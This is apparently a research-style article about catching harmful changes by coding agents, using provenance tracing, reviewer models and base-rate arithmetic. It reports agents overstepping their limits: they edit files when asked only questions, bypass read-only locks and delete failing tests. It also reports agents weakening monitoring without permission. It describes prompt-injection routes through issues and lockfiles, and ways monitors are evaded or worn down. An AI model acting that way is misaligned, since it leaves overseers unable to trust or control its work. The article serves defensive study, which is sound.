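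Anthropic says it removes tool results from the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. That statement doesn't cover the newer reviews on Anthropic's servers.

Removing tool results often leaves the classifier unable to determine where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a specific job number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Similarly, if the agent runs a command that shows a repository is public, the classifier receives the command but not its output.

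Anthropic has filled some of these gaps with facts that the harness collects itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public. Part of the improvement in Apollo's retest came from information of this kind. A stranger has much less control over these facts than over the text of an issue, so they give the classifier context with fairly little risk.

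OpenAI lets its reviewer read relevant tool outputs. If the agent tries to contact an unfamiliar server, those outputs may show that the address came from a stranger's issue and not from the user. But the reviewer then has to read what the stranger wrote, which could mislead it as well as the agent.

The evidence doesn't settle how much context the second model should get. Anthropic's classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it received the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Neither result measures resistance to prompt injection. By contrast, OpenAI found that giving a code-review model access to the whole repository and the ability to run programs improved both recall and precision. However,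 that model looks for mistakes in code and may need more context than one deciding whether to allow a single command.

The doctored lockfile from the Trail of Bits demonstration would be hard to catch with either approach. Auto mode's classifier could receive the new download address if the agent typed it into an edit and later committed it, but would not receive the issue that supplied it. If a package manager wrote the address, the classifier would receive only the install command, and by default auto mode allows the agent to install packages that the project already declares. Codex's reviewer could receive both the issue and the address, but only if the agent asked to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer would then have to recognize that the address came from the issue.

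## The view that a change should be traced to the text that caused it

Supporters of tracing want the harness to link each change to the text that caused it, a link researchers call the change's provenance. An edit caused by a stranger's text is suspect, even if it looks as ordinary in the diff as the doctored address in the Trail of Bits lockfile.

Tracing also doesn't depend on recognising an attack by its wording. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe planted text that read like a routine company procedure and got past a detector that searches outside text for planted instructions. They also advise against asking the agent why it acted, because a misled agent can invent a good reason. They focus instead on which text drove the action. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also concludes from several recent defences that harm can come from a text's influence and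 not only from its content.

### Labels that follow the text

The oldest way to trace influence is information-flow control, which predates language models by decades. It gives each piece of data a label and passes the label on to anything derived from that data. For this purpose, the label records how far the author is trusted. If an output has several inputs, it gets the lowest of their labels:

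label(output) = min(label(input 1), …, label(input n)).

*SPA* (2026) applies this rule to language models. A model's summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. If the agent takes a step only because of something in the email, that step also gets the email's untrusted label, even if it repeats none of the email's words.

GitHub's integrity filtering is a practical example of such labels. GitHub Next lists five levels, based on who wrote something and whether a maintainer has endorsed it:

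| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| unapproved | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| none | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| blocked | Content from users the maintainers have blocked |

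A maintainer sets a minimum level for each workflow, and GitHub removes any content below that level before the agent receives it. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for agents that review or refactor code and "unapproved" for agents that sort incoming issues.

This filter controls what the agent sees, so it prevents some bad edits but doesn't trace any. With the minimum set to "approved", it would also hide a newcomer's issue about the date bug from the agent until a maintainer raised the issue to that level by adding a designated label or emoji reaction. This endorses the whole issue, so in a case like the Trail of Bits one, the maintainer would endorse the hidden text along with the visible request.

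The security model behind the filter also forbids an agent to write to anything that requires more trust than the agent's label provides. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes this in a running program, where reading untrusted data lowers the agent's label and a later write to a more trusted destination fails. A project could require "approved" for changes to the CI workflow and AGENTS.md but accept a lower level for src/dates.py. Once the agent had read the stranger's issue, the harness would refuse edits to the first two files. An agent that had read only the maintainers' text could still edit them. This is much like a protected-file rule, except that it applies only after the agent has read something untrusted.

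### When every edit gets the lowest label

The date fix also shows where labels stop being useful. The agent's context contains the maintainer's request, the project's code and a newcomer's issue. Because the issue's level is "none", all five changed files also get "none". The labels are correct under the rule, but they don't separate the good edits from the bad ones.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that software can follow each value through each calculation in an ordinary program, but nobody can yet do this precisely inside a language model. The only safe assumption is therefore that an output carries the labels of everything the model read, which security researchers call label explosion. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), models can strip labels off when they paraphrase and combine their inputs,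 but distrusting everything derived from outside text could block much of the agent's useful work.

Some researchers are trying to make the labels finer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much each input contributed to an output. It also suggests placing more trust in some outside text, such as signed documentation or code from an authenticated maintainer, since agents may have good reason to follow it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which tracks influence from outside sources to risky destinations, including file writes.

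CaMeL, an earlier system, avoids the problem by having the model plan its steps before it sees any outside text. Tests by He and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while attackers plant text in the tool results. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack the agent completed 38% of its tasks, compared with 58% without a defence. Planning first would be even harder for a bug fix, because the agent usually has to read the issue before it can tell which files to change.

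### Running the step again

Another approach, which doesn't require labelling the text, is to change what the agent reads and check whether it still takes the same action. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs a second copy of the agent alongside the first. The copy receives the same tool outputs, but it has a neutral prompt that normally calls for no tools instead of the user's task. A legitimate action should depend on the task, so the copy shouldn't propose it. If both propose nearly the same tool call, the outside text was enough to produce it, and MELON raises an alarm.

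The copy of the agent has no real task, so it may follow a planted instruction several steps before the main agent does. MELON therefore stores the copy's tool calls and compares each of the main agent's calls with all of them. Combined with a defence that adds reminders to the prompt, MELON cut attack success on GPT-4o to 0.32%, while the agent still completed about 69% of its tasks.

AttriGuard does roughly the opposite. It keeps the user's task and weakens the outside text, in four steps:

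1. A model rewrites each tool result. It turns anything that looks like a tool call into an ordinary sentence, and anything addressed to the reader into a statement about what the text says. A stricter setting also tones down claims that some action is necessary.
2. A second copy of the agent receives the rewritten text, along with the main agent's actual past actions, and proposes the next step. Keeping the past actions the same prevents the two from drifting apart for harmless reasons.
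3. If the copy proposes exactly the same call, the harness runs it. If the copy uses the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's task.
4. If the copy doesn't use that tool at all, the harness blocks the call and reminds the agent of the task.

The main agent keeps reading the original text, because the rewriting can lose details that it needs.

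He and colleagues compared these defences on AgentDojo. In their adaptive test, the attacker knew how the defence worked and could make up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | Not reported | 11 seconds |
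| MELON | 54.4% | 0.3% | 82.0% | 17 seconds |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 6.6% | 32 seconds |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | Not reported | 165 seconds |

MELON stopped nearly all fixed attacks but failed against an attacker who adjusted to it, so success against fixed attacks doesn't show that a defence will stop adaptive ones. AttriGuard did far better, though its developers ran the test themselves and used the stricter setting for the adaptive attacks. The rise in completed tasks probably isn't a general benefit, because the share completed with Llama 3.3 fell from 60% to 54%.

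Long sessions may cause more problems. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, AttriGuard cut Llama's completion rate by about 20 percentage points. He et al. think the harness blocked legitimate calls because the model's choices varied too much between the two runs. A coding agent can make hundreds of calls for one request. The extra model calls also add delay. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes existing flow-tracking methods as too slow for agents that need to respond quickly.

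### Scoring each piece of text

Rerunning a step gives a yes or no for each action, but it doesn't identify the text responsible. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, score each text separately. Let C be everything in the agent's context, Y the action it proposes, and X one piece of C, such as the user's request or an issue. The score is the fall in the action's log-probability when X is removed:

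Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

A piece of text scores high if the action depended heavily on it. CausalArmor flags the action if any outside text scores higher than the user's request. An adjustable margin can make this test stricter or more lenient. To apply the margin, CausalArmor divides the scores by the action's length.

Suppose the maintainer has described the date bug in the request, and the agent has also read the stranger's issue. The probabilities below are invented, and real edits would have far smaller ones, but only the ratios matter.

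| Proposed edit | P with everything | P without the request | P without the issue | Δ(request) | Δ(issue) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download command in the CI workflow | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 6.40 | Flag |
| Time-zone conversion in src/dates.py | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.40 | 1.79 | Pass |

Removing the request lowers the probability of the workflow edit only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.50, which is a log ratio of 0.18. Removing the issue lowers it from 0.60 to 0.001, a log ratio of 6.40. The conversion depends on both texts, but more on the request.

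Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so CausalArmor estimates them with a smaller model, and only before actions with side effects, such as writing files or sending messages. When it flags a text, another model removes the suspicious instructions from it. The harness also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the text, then prompts the agent for a new action. When the reasoning was left in, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, apparently because it led the agent back to the planted task. An auditor will want to see that reasoning, so the audit trail needs its own copy.

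Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor on a simulated shop where an attacker could read the conversation and adapt the planted text to it. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor reduced attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%, but task completion also fell from 73.6% to 71.0% and running time rose by 38%.

CausalArmor treats each tool result as one text, so it could identify the issue as the source of the workflow edit, but not the specific sentence in the issue. Kim and colleagues also warn that an attacker could spread an instruction over several texts so that none scores highly.

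### HARDE and an unwanted collaborator

*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to do the tracing. This monitor reads the session so far and judges whether a proposed action serves the user's request or came from somewhere else, without removing text or calculating probabilities. It is therefore a reviewer model that specifically checks where actions came from. A trigger decides which actions the monitor should examine, and a feedback step tells the agent how to continue after a block.

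The HARDE procedure tunes these three parts. A coding agent changes one part at a time, records how each change affects safety and task completion, and then uses those notes to revise the parts over up to ten rounds. The measure is safe success, the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack fails.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | No defence | HARDE with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as monitor | HARDE with Qwen3-8B as monitor |
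|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | Tool outputs | 81.6% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Misleading information from the environment | 62.7% | 76.4% | 74.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | A hidden side task in the system prompt | 16.1% | 50.0% | 35.7% |

AgentDyn comes closest to the situation of a coding agent reading an issue, and some of its tasks involve GitHub. The undefended agent already resisted 87% of its attacks, so there was limited room for improvement. SHADE-Arena has only 17 cases, three of which were used for tuning.

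Tuning matters a great deal. An untuned Qwen3-8B monitor stopped every attack in AgentDyn but blocked so much else that safe success was 13.6%. Liu and colleagues found that this smaller model was worse at tracing sources through long sessions, so its tuned version relied more on simple rules in the trigger.

In their repository example, a user asks the agent to upload new files to GitHub. One of them, formulas.md, contains a planted request to add an outsider as a collaborator, and the agent proposes inviting that person. The monitor gives the action a suspicion score of 95, above the blocking threshold of 75, because the idea came from the file and not from the user. The agent then returns to the upload, runs into a conflict in formulas.md, restores the clean version from the server and finishes the upload.

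The blocked action was an invitation rather than a file edit, though an outsider who became a collaborator might later change files directly. Inviting collaborators is normal on GitHub, so the main evidence against this invitation was the text that prompted it. Like Codex's reviewer, this monitor has to read the planted text. The benchmarks' attacks weren't written to fool the monitor, so the results don't show how well it would resist attacks designed to do so.

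### When the task depends on a stranger's issue

All these methods have trouble with ordinary bug fixes, because fixing a reported bug means acting on the report. Suppose the maintainer's whole request is "fix the bug in this issue". Without the issue, the agent doesn't know what to fix, so the probability of the correct edit to src/dates.py might fall from 0.60 to 0.001. The probability might fall only to 0.30 without the request, because the agent could still guess what to do. The issue then scores 6.40 and the request 0.69, and CausalArmor would flag the correct fix along with the download command. MELON could make a similar mistake if its second copy read the issue and started on the repair.

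Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on tasks other than coding in *Influence Is Not Authority*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user supplies Alice's account number in one version, and the agent looks it up with a legitimate tool in the other. The transfer is the same in both versions, and the user has authorised it. They built 24 such pairs and scored them with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's method, using two models.

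In all 24 pairs, under both models, the action looked more like an attack when the value came from the tool. Changing the action to one the user hadn't authorised, such as paying someone else, also made it look worse on average, but this moved the score less than the harmless change of source did.

No threshold fully separated unauthorised actions from authorised ones. With one of the two models, flagging every action that depended more on outside text than on the request caught 36 of 48 unauthorised actions (75% recall), but also flagged 30 of 48 matching authorised ones (a 62.5% false positive rate). Moving the threshold far enough to avoid flagging any authorised action left recall at 25% for that model and 37.5% for the other.

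AttriGuard did no better at this stage. It blocked 113 of 240 authorised calls and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Its judge blocked a larger share of the unauthorised calls that reached it than of the authorised ones, but 138 unauthorised calls skipped the judge because they had an exact match in the second run, compared with 70 authorised calls.

AttriGuard looked better in complete runs. On 14 tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. In 12 of the 13 cases where the harness blocked an unauthorised action, the agent recovered and did what the user wanted. The harness also blocked an authorised action nine times, and the agent never recovered. These false positives were more serious than those in auto mode, where a false positive usually leads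 to one retry.

### Facts and instructions

AttriGuard tries to solve the problem by letting outside text supply facts but not decide what the agent does. It rewrites the text before the agent sees it again. In the date bug's issue, the fact that "the page shows yesterday's date in Sydney" stays much as it was, while a sentence telling the agent to edit the workflow becomes a report that the text recommends the edit. If the agent then no longer proposes the edit, the instruction probably caused the original proposal.

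Models do seem to represent this difference internally. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) could tell from a model's internal state whether it was treating text as an instruction or as data, even when the content and format changed. Using that signal to change the model's behaviour was less reliable, because the effect depended on where in the text they intervened. An auditor would only need to read the signal, but outsiders can't access the internal state of most commercial models.

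The distinction fails when the user lets the outside text decide what the agent should do. He et al. exclude requests like "complete the to-do list in this file", because anyone who can edit the file can then add tasks without tricking the agent. They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either for this reason or because the attack needed no tools. "Do whatever this issue asks" has the same weakness, which is another reason to treat an issue only as evidence about the bug.

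False facts are harder to deal with. AttriGuard deliberately preserves factual content when it rewrites text, so if an issue gives the wrong download address for a package, the agent may propose the same lockfile edit in both runs. Similarly, Liu and colleagues say that a monitor that only examines actions may miss some attacks in Agent-SafetyBench, because these corrupt the information the agent relies on without causing an obviously harmful action.

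A maintainer can make tracing more useful by describing the bug in the request. Ahad and colleagues also examined 29 decisions from ordinary tasks without an attack. The user's text was the main influence in 75% of cases when the user had supplied the value an action needed, compared with 17% when the agent had to look the value up. The sample is small, but the difference is expected from the scoring method. If the maintainer writes that dates should appear correctly in every time zone, the edit to src/dates.py can be explained without the stranger's text, and the workflow edit stands out. The lockfile still needs a separate check, because tracing could show that the new address came from the issue but not whether the address was right.

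## Whether harmful changes can be told from useful extra work

All five views need to distinguish extra work that the user would welcome from changes they would reject. A maintainer approving edits does this by judgement, a protected-file list does it by path, and a reviewer model tries to infer the difference from the request. The request seldom contains enough information for this. A user who asks an agent to "fix the date bug" hasn't said whether it may add a note about date storage to AGENTS.md, and two maintainers of the same project could disagree about whether they wanted one.

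### Where people draw the line

An agent that answers a question by editing files will please some users and annoy others. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a model playing the user continued real coding sessions by asking only questions, such as why something ran slowly. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one case, DeepSeek was asked how feasible a change would be, and it made the change and reported that it was feasible. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* that agents in real sessions also treated questions as permission to change code.

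Another model judged whether each question-only session contained such an edit, and a person judged ten of the same sessions without seeing its verdicts. They disagreed on three, in which the agent had edited only comments, Markdown or a context document. The person thought these edits too minor to count. With the ten sessions weighted to represent all 300, the person agreed with only 55% of the model's positive verdicts. The researchers kept the model's stricter rule, which counts any edit. The person's rule, though natural, would be risky in an audit because AGENTS.md is also a Markdown file.

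Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who rated 125 agent actions such as installing a package. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of them safe, and the cautious reviewer rated 45 safe. Agreement among all three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, and Turan chose mostly hard cases. But if maintainers differ even half as much, a check's measured recall will depend on whose labels the test used.

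### Five harmful changes among 10,000

Even if everyone agreed on which changes are harmful and which are useful extra work, harmful changes would still be rare. The precision formula given earlier shows how much that limits what a reviewer can learn from a flag.

This example assumes an invented rate of 5 harmful changes in 10,000. The error rates below come from Anthropic's classifier, which classifies tool calls and lets most ordinary file edits through without checking them.

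| Check | Harmful changes flagged | Harmless changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages (83% recall, 0.4% false positives) | About 4 of 5 | About 40 of 9,995 | 9% |
| Fast filter alone (93.4% recall, 8.5% false positives) | Between 4 and 5 of 5 | About 850 of 9,995 | 0.5% |

The fast filter has the better recall, but someone would have to read roughly 180 flags to find each harmful change. The reason is easier to see if the formula is rewritten as odds, where p is again the share of changes that are harmful (the prevalence), R is recall and F is the false positive rate:

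odds that a flag is right = p / (1 − p) × R / F.

Raising recall from 83% to the maximum of 100% would improve these odds by only about a fifth. Lowering the false positive rate can improve them without limit. For half the flags in this example to be right, that rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.04%.

Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a site that logs a million records a day, twenty of which come from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% would be real. But if it raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only 2% would be real, even if it caught every intrusion.

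A detector may therefore be less precise in ordinary use than in a test. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector caught 82% of the tool calls in which an agent leaked data and flagged 5.5% of the calls in sessions where the agent refused to leak data. Its precision, the share of flagged calls that were real leaks, was 24%. If only five calls in 10,000 were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision below 1%.

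### What false flags do to the reviewer

A check with low precision can still be worth using. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm and 50 to a miss, meaning an action that should have been blocked but was let through. With these penalties, the two-stage check adds 40 in false alarms and avoids about 200 in misses, while the fast filter adds 850 and avoids about 230. Turan chose these penalties, and a project that handles payments might set the penalty for a miss far higher.

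This calculation holds only if the reviewer reads the fortieth flag as carefully as the first, which Axelsson doubted. No one had tested this in computer security when he wrote, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm when half its warnings are false. He expected them to stop caring altogether if only 2% of the warnings were real.

Turan simulated reviewer fatigue with a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and then becomes steadily less reliable. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions were sent. Because the simulation assumes fatigue, it shows only that extra flags can make a project less safe if people tire in roughly this way. It also suggests that an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one harmful action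 among many harmless ones that the check will flag.

Flagging very few changes may also cause problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers who see only rare anomalies may forget what ordinary behaviour looks like. A project could guard against this by mixing a few routine diffs into the review queue.

### Ways to improve the odds

Checking only the changes from sessions in which the agent read external content can raise precision. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 changes come from such sessions, including four of the five harmful ones. The two-stage check would then flag about 3.3 harmful changes and 8 harmless ones, which would raise its precision from 9% to 29%, but the fifth harmful change would go unchecked.

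This gain depends entirely on the assumption that harmful changes are concentrated in those sessions. If they were spread evenly, only one of the five would be among the 2,000 changes, and precision would stay at 9%. Changes caused by prompt injection are likely to be concentrated there, but overeager actions are unlikely to be, because they can happen without any outside content. An agent that takes its tasks from public issues reads external content in nearly every session, so the restriction would exclude very little.

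Another way is to report a change only when two checks both flag it. If the checks fail independently, their false positive rates multiply, so adding a check with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate to the two-stage classifier would leave about 3.3 correct flags and 2 false ones, a precision of 62%. But checks often fail on the same changes. A legitimate lockfile edit may be outside the expected set, on the protected list and unusual for the project, so checks for each of these would all wrongly flag it. If the added check also flagged all 40 harmless changes that the classifier flags, precision would fall to 8%, slightly worse than with the classifier alone. A check of the diff and a check of where the text came from are less likely to fail on the same changes than two models reading the same transcript.

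A project can also rank changes by suspicion instead of raising alarms, and let the reviewer read down the list as time allows. This avoids a choice that *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes, between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. The project doesn't have to pick a threshold, and the reviewer's workload stays fixed even when the agent makes more changes than usual.

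Ranking doesn't remove the base-rate problem. Researchers often score a ranking by the chance that it places a random harmful case above a random harmless one. At a score of 99%, a harmful change among 9,995 harmless ones would have, on average, about 100 of them ranked above it, so a reviewer who reads the top twenty could easily miss it. The list becomes more useful if it also reflects how much damage each change could do, so that a doubtful workflow edit comes before an equally doubtful comment.

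Users can help most directly by stating the scope before the agent starts. In the benchmark mentioned earlier, from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code took unrequested actions only when the prompt didn't state the authorised scope. Removing the statement raised the rate of such actions by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every model compared in this way. An agent may still break a written rule, however. In the continuation audits, each of the three models bypassed a file's read-only lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After the project's instructions forbade this, two of them stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

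A scope statement should make harmful extra changes rarer, which by itself lowers the precision of any check. But it should also reduce the harmless extra changes that cause false flags, and it gives the check a written boundary to compare changes with. The project is safer even if precision doesn't improve.

### Flagging scope or flagging harm

Some researchers would count every out-of-scope change as a fault, whatever caused it and whether or not it did damage. Qu and colleagues define an overeager action a as one for which

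a ∉ A and (W(a) ≠ ∅ or S(a) ≠ ∅),

where A is the set of actions the prompt authorises, openly or by implication, W(a) is whatever the action changes, and S(a) is whatever it reads from a list of sensitive places. Editing a file always changes something, so under this definition every unauthorised edit counts, including a corrected spelling in a README.

The case for this rule is that scope is easier to judge than harm. Tang and colleagues had two people label the same 100 failures. The labelers agreed 79% of the time on the kind of failure, such as overreach or faulty code, and 71% of the time on how much damage it did. A model given the same task matched the agreed labels 84% of the time for kind but only 64% for damage. For example, a reviewer who asked only whether the doctored lockfile looked dangerous could have approved it.

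The argument against flagging every out-of-scope change is that it would produce too many false flags. Goel and colleagues found that about 11% of the code blocks in agents' patches were unneeded. If 11% of harmless changes were out of scope, the check would produce about 1,100 false flags for every five harmful changes, a precision below 0.5%. It would also miss harm inside requested work, such as the secrets that Ghostcommit hid in a file the developer had asked for.

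Anthropic takes the opposite approach in auto mode, where the block rules target harm. Ordinary edits inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later through version control. Tang and colleagues' data partly support this approach. They found 16,118 failures in 20,574 sessions, and 90.5% of those failures did no more than create extra work for the developer or reduce their trust. Eleven failures caused damage that was hard to reverse.

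Those figures make agents look safer than they are, because Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. A poisoned lockfile that nobody noticed would not be in the data. The researchers also point out that developers often corrected the agent before damage could spread, which someone who has left the agent to work alone can't do.

The continuation audits avoid choosing between deviation and consequence by scoring each separately from 1 to 10. Deviation measures how far an action went beyond what the user authorised and whether the agent was open about it. Consequence measures how far the damage spreads and how hard it is to undo. A single score would have obscured one of two edits in the date-parsing case described earlier, a worked example from the judge's instructions. Deleting the failing tests sets the deviation score at 8, because the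 user had told the agent to stay inside the parser. The unrequested build setting sets the consequence score at 5, because it affects the whole team.

For an audit of file changes, two scores seem better than either rule alone. A large consequence can justify interrupting someone, while small unrequested edits can wait in a list that the maintainer accepts or rejects together. However, the audits score consequence only for actions outside the user's request, so harm hidden in a requested file would get the lowest score. To avoid this, an auditor needs to score consequence for every change.

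### What labelled sessions could settle

Which rule works better depends on how often harmful changes occur, and current estimates differ widely. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of the sessions in a public dataset. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over tens of millions of coding sessions, or fewer than one in 10,000, and that many of those came from deliberate tests. The two figures count different things in different settings, but if the two-stage error rates applied to whole sessions, precision would be about 80% at the higher prevalence and at most 2% at the lower one.

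Better evidence would come from a large sample of real sessions in which people had labelled every change separately for scope and harm. *SWE-chat* (2026), the public dataset behind the 1.9% figure, is a promising place to start. By September 2026 it covered 707 repositories, and it marks where users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. These marks record only what users noticed, so someone would still have to look for harmful changes that users accepted.

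People need to check the labels, because models report too many problems. When Tang and colleagues had a model list failures, a second pass rejected nearly half of the 29,896 it found. Often the model had flagged an agent for not meeting the model's own standard, although the developer had no complaint. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a small test of coding agents, a human reviewer rejected all 31 of an automatic checker's raw findings.

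Labelling every change by hand would be slow. If five in 10,000 changes are harmful, a team would have to label 100,000 to find about fifty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labelling the flagged cases to estimate false alarms, and weighting any uneven sample to match the mix of cases the check handles in use. The estimate of recall then depends heavily on the unflagged changes. In the example, the two-stage check leaves about 9,956 changes unflagged. If a team labelled 1,000 of these and found one harmful change, that would suggest about ten among all 9,956, and the estimate of recall would fall from 83% to below 30%. If the team found none, there could still be as many as thirty, at the usual 95% confidence level.

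## Whether checking can wait until the work is finished

Even an accurate check does little good if it comes too late. Auto mode doesn't run its classifier on most edits inside the project, because Anthropic reasons that the user can review them later through version control.

That reasoning holds only if nothing acts on the edited file before someone reviews it and the reviewer can still restore the earlier version. A changed comment in src/dates.py meets both conditions, but the agent's other edits in the time-zone example may not.

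| File | What may act on the edit first | When |
|---|---|---|
| src/dates.py and its test | The agent's own test run | Often minutes after the edit |
| The lockfile | The package manager | At the next install, perhaps in the same session |
| The CI workflow | The build system | After someone pushes the change |
| AGENTS.md | A coding agent | At the start of the next session, or sooner |

### When version control is enough

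Git can restore any file it tracks, but agents also damage files it doesn't track. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 207 reports of incidents and demonstrated attacks. Among cases where the recovery outcome was known, 31% were easy to recover from, for instance with Git, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% caused permanent loss, sometimes of work the user hadn't yet committed. In 42% of reports, the harm reached beyond the project. These figures surely overstate the danger of an ordinary edit, since few people report a mistake they undid in seconds.

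Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, .git, which an agent may be able to delete or overwrite. A reviewer who relies on that history needs a copy that the agent can't reach.

Anthropic's engineering article on auto mode mentions no exceptions for particular project files, but the company's *Choose a permission mode*, as it stood in September 2026, describes some. Writes to the protected paths mentioned earlier go to the classifier, even if one of the user's allow rules covers them. These paths are mainly settings for editors, shells, Git, package managers and Claude Code itself, and include none of the five files in the date fix. The CI workflow may still reach the classifier when the agent commits it, but AGENTS.md could steer another session before then.

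### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, gives some idea of how much the exemption matters. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, uses 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In each, the user's aim is clear, but the request leaves open which things the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how risky the action is.

According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the requests cover four tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up artifacts (the files a build produces). For each task, the researchers combined four levels of specificity, four of possible damage and two of risk, which gives 32 requests. Claude Code ran them in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus then labelled each action as safe or unsafe, with some human verification.

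The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were edits inside the project that never reached the classifier. The classifier checked the other 160, missing 70.3% of the unsafe actions and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones.

| What auto mode did | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
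|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocked the action | 27 | 22 |
| The classifier allowed the action | 64 | 47 |
| The edit skipped the classifier | 51 | 42 |

The exemption therefore accounts for 51 of the 115 misses. Ending it would have prevented only some of them, because the classifier missed most of the unsafe actions it did check. At the same error rates, it would have caught about 15 of the 51 unsafe edits and wrongly blocked about 13 of the 42 safe ones. The overall miss rate would have fallen from 81% to about 70%.

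Auto mode did worst on artifact cleanup, where it missed 92.9% of unsafe actions. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, agents instead edited the files that recorded the system's state. Ji and colleagues conclude that auto mode is designed on the assumption that dangerous actions go through the shell, while agents routinely get the same effect by editing a file. The tool was missing because of how the test was set up, though, and an agent with a working one might have edited fewer files.

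Ji and colleagues say that their 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because every AmPermBench request is ambiguous by design, which makes the workload fundamentally different. The benchmark also tests operations work more than programming, and it predates some of auto mode's current rules. It therefore provides stronger evidence that the exemption covers unsafe edits than it does about how often such edits occur.

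It also doesn't measure what a later review would catch. It scores each action separately, so an unsafe edit counts as a miss even if the user could restore the file five minutes later. Whether restoring the file would help depends on what reads it in the meantime. Suppose a state file lists the builds that a company wants to keep, and a nightly program deletes all the others. If an agent removes an entry in the afternoon, the program deletes that build overnight, and restoring the list from Git the next morning doesn't bring the build back.

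### Settings that take effect at once

In two flaws from 2025, an agent's edit could remove a safeguard or start a program before anyone could read a diff. In one of them, CVE-2025-53773, outside text could lead GitHub Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code to change the project's settings so that its commands no longer needed approval. Because Copilot wrote the change straight to disk, a reviewer would have found it in the diff only after the commands had run. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025.

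CVE-2025-54135, the Cursor flaw mentioned earlier, let an attacker run commands through a new configuration file. Cursor asked for approval before the agent changed an existing file of this kind, but not before it created one. The company fixed this in its 1.3 releases.

Each fix closed one particular route, and other products have had to close their own. Claude Code's protected paths now include .mcp.json, its tool configuration file. It also ignores a project settings file that would start sessions in auto mode or with permission checks bypassed, so an agent can't edit that file to put its next session in either mode.

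### Files that steer the next run

An instruction file can have a similar effect without changing any permission. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found this problem in an OpenAI workflow that uses Codex to look for duplicate issues. A public issue could lead one run to create a file that then influenced a second run. Finding duplicates isn't supposed to change any code, so a maintainer would have had little reason to look for a diff between the two runs.

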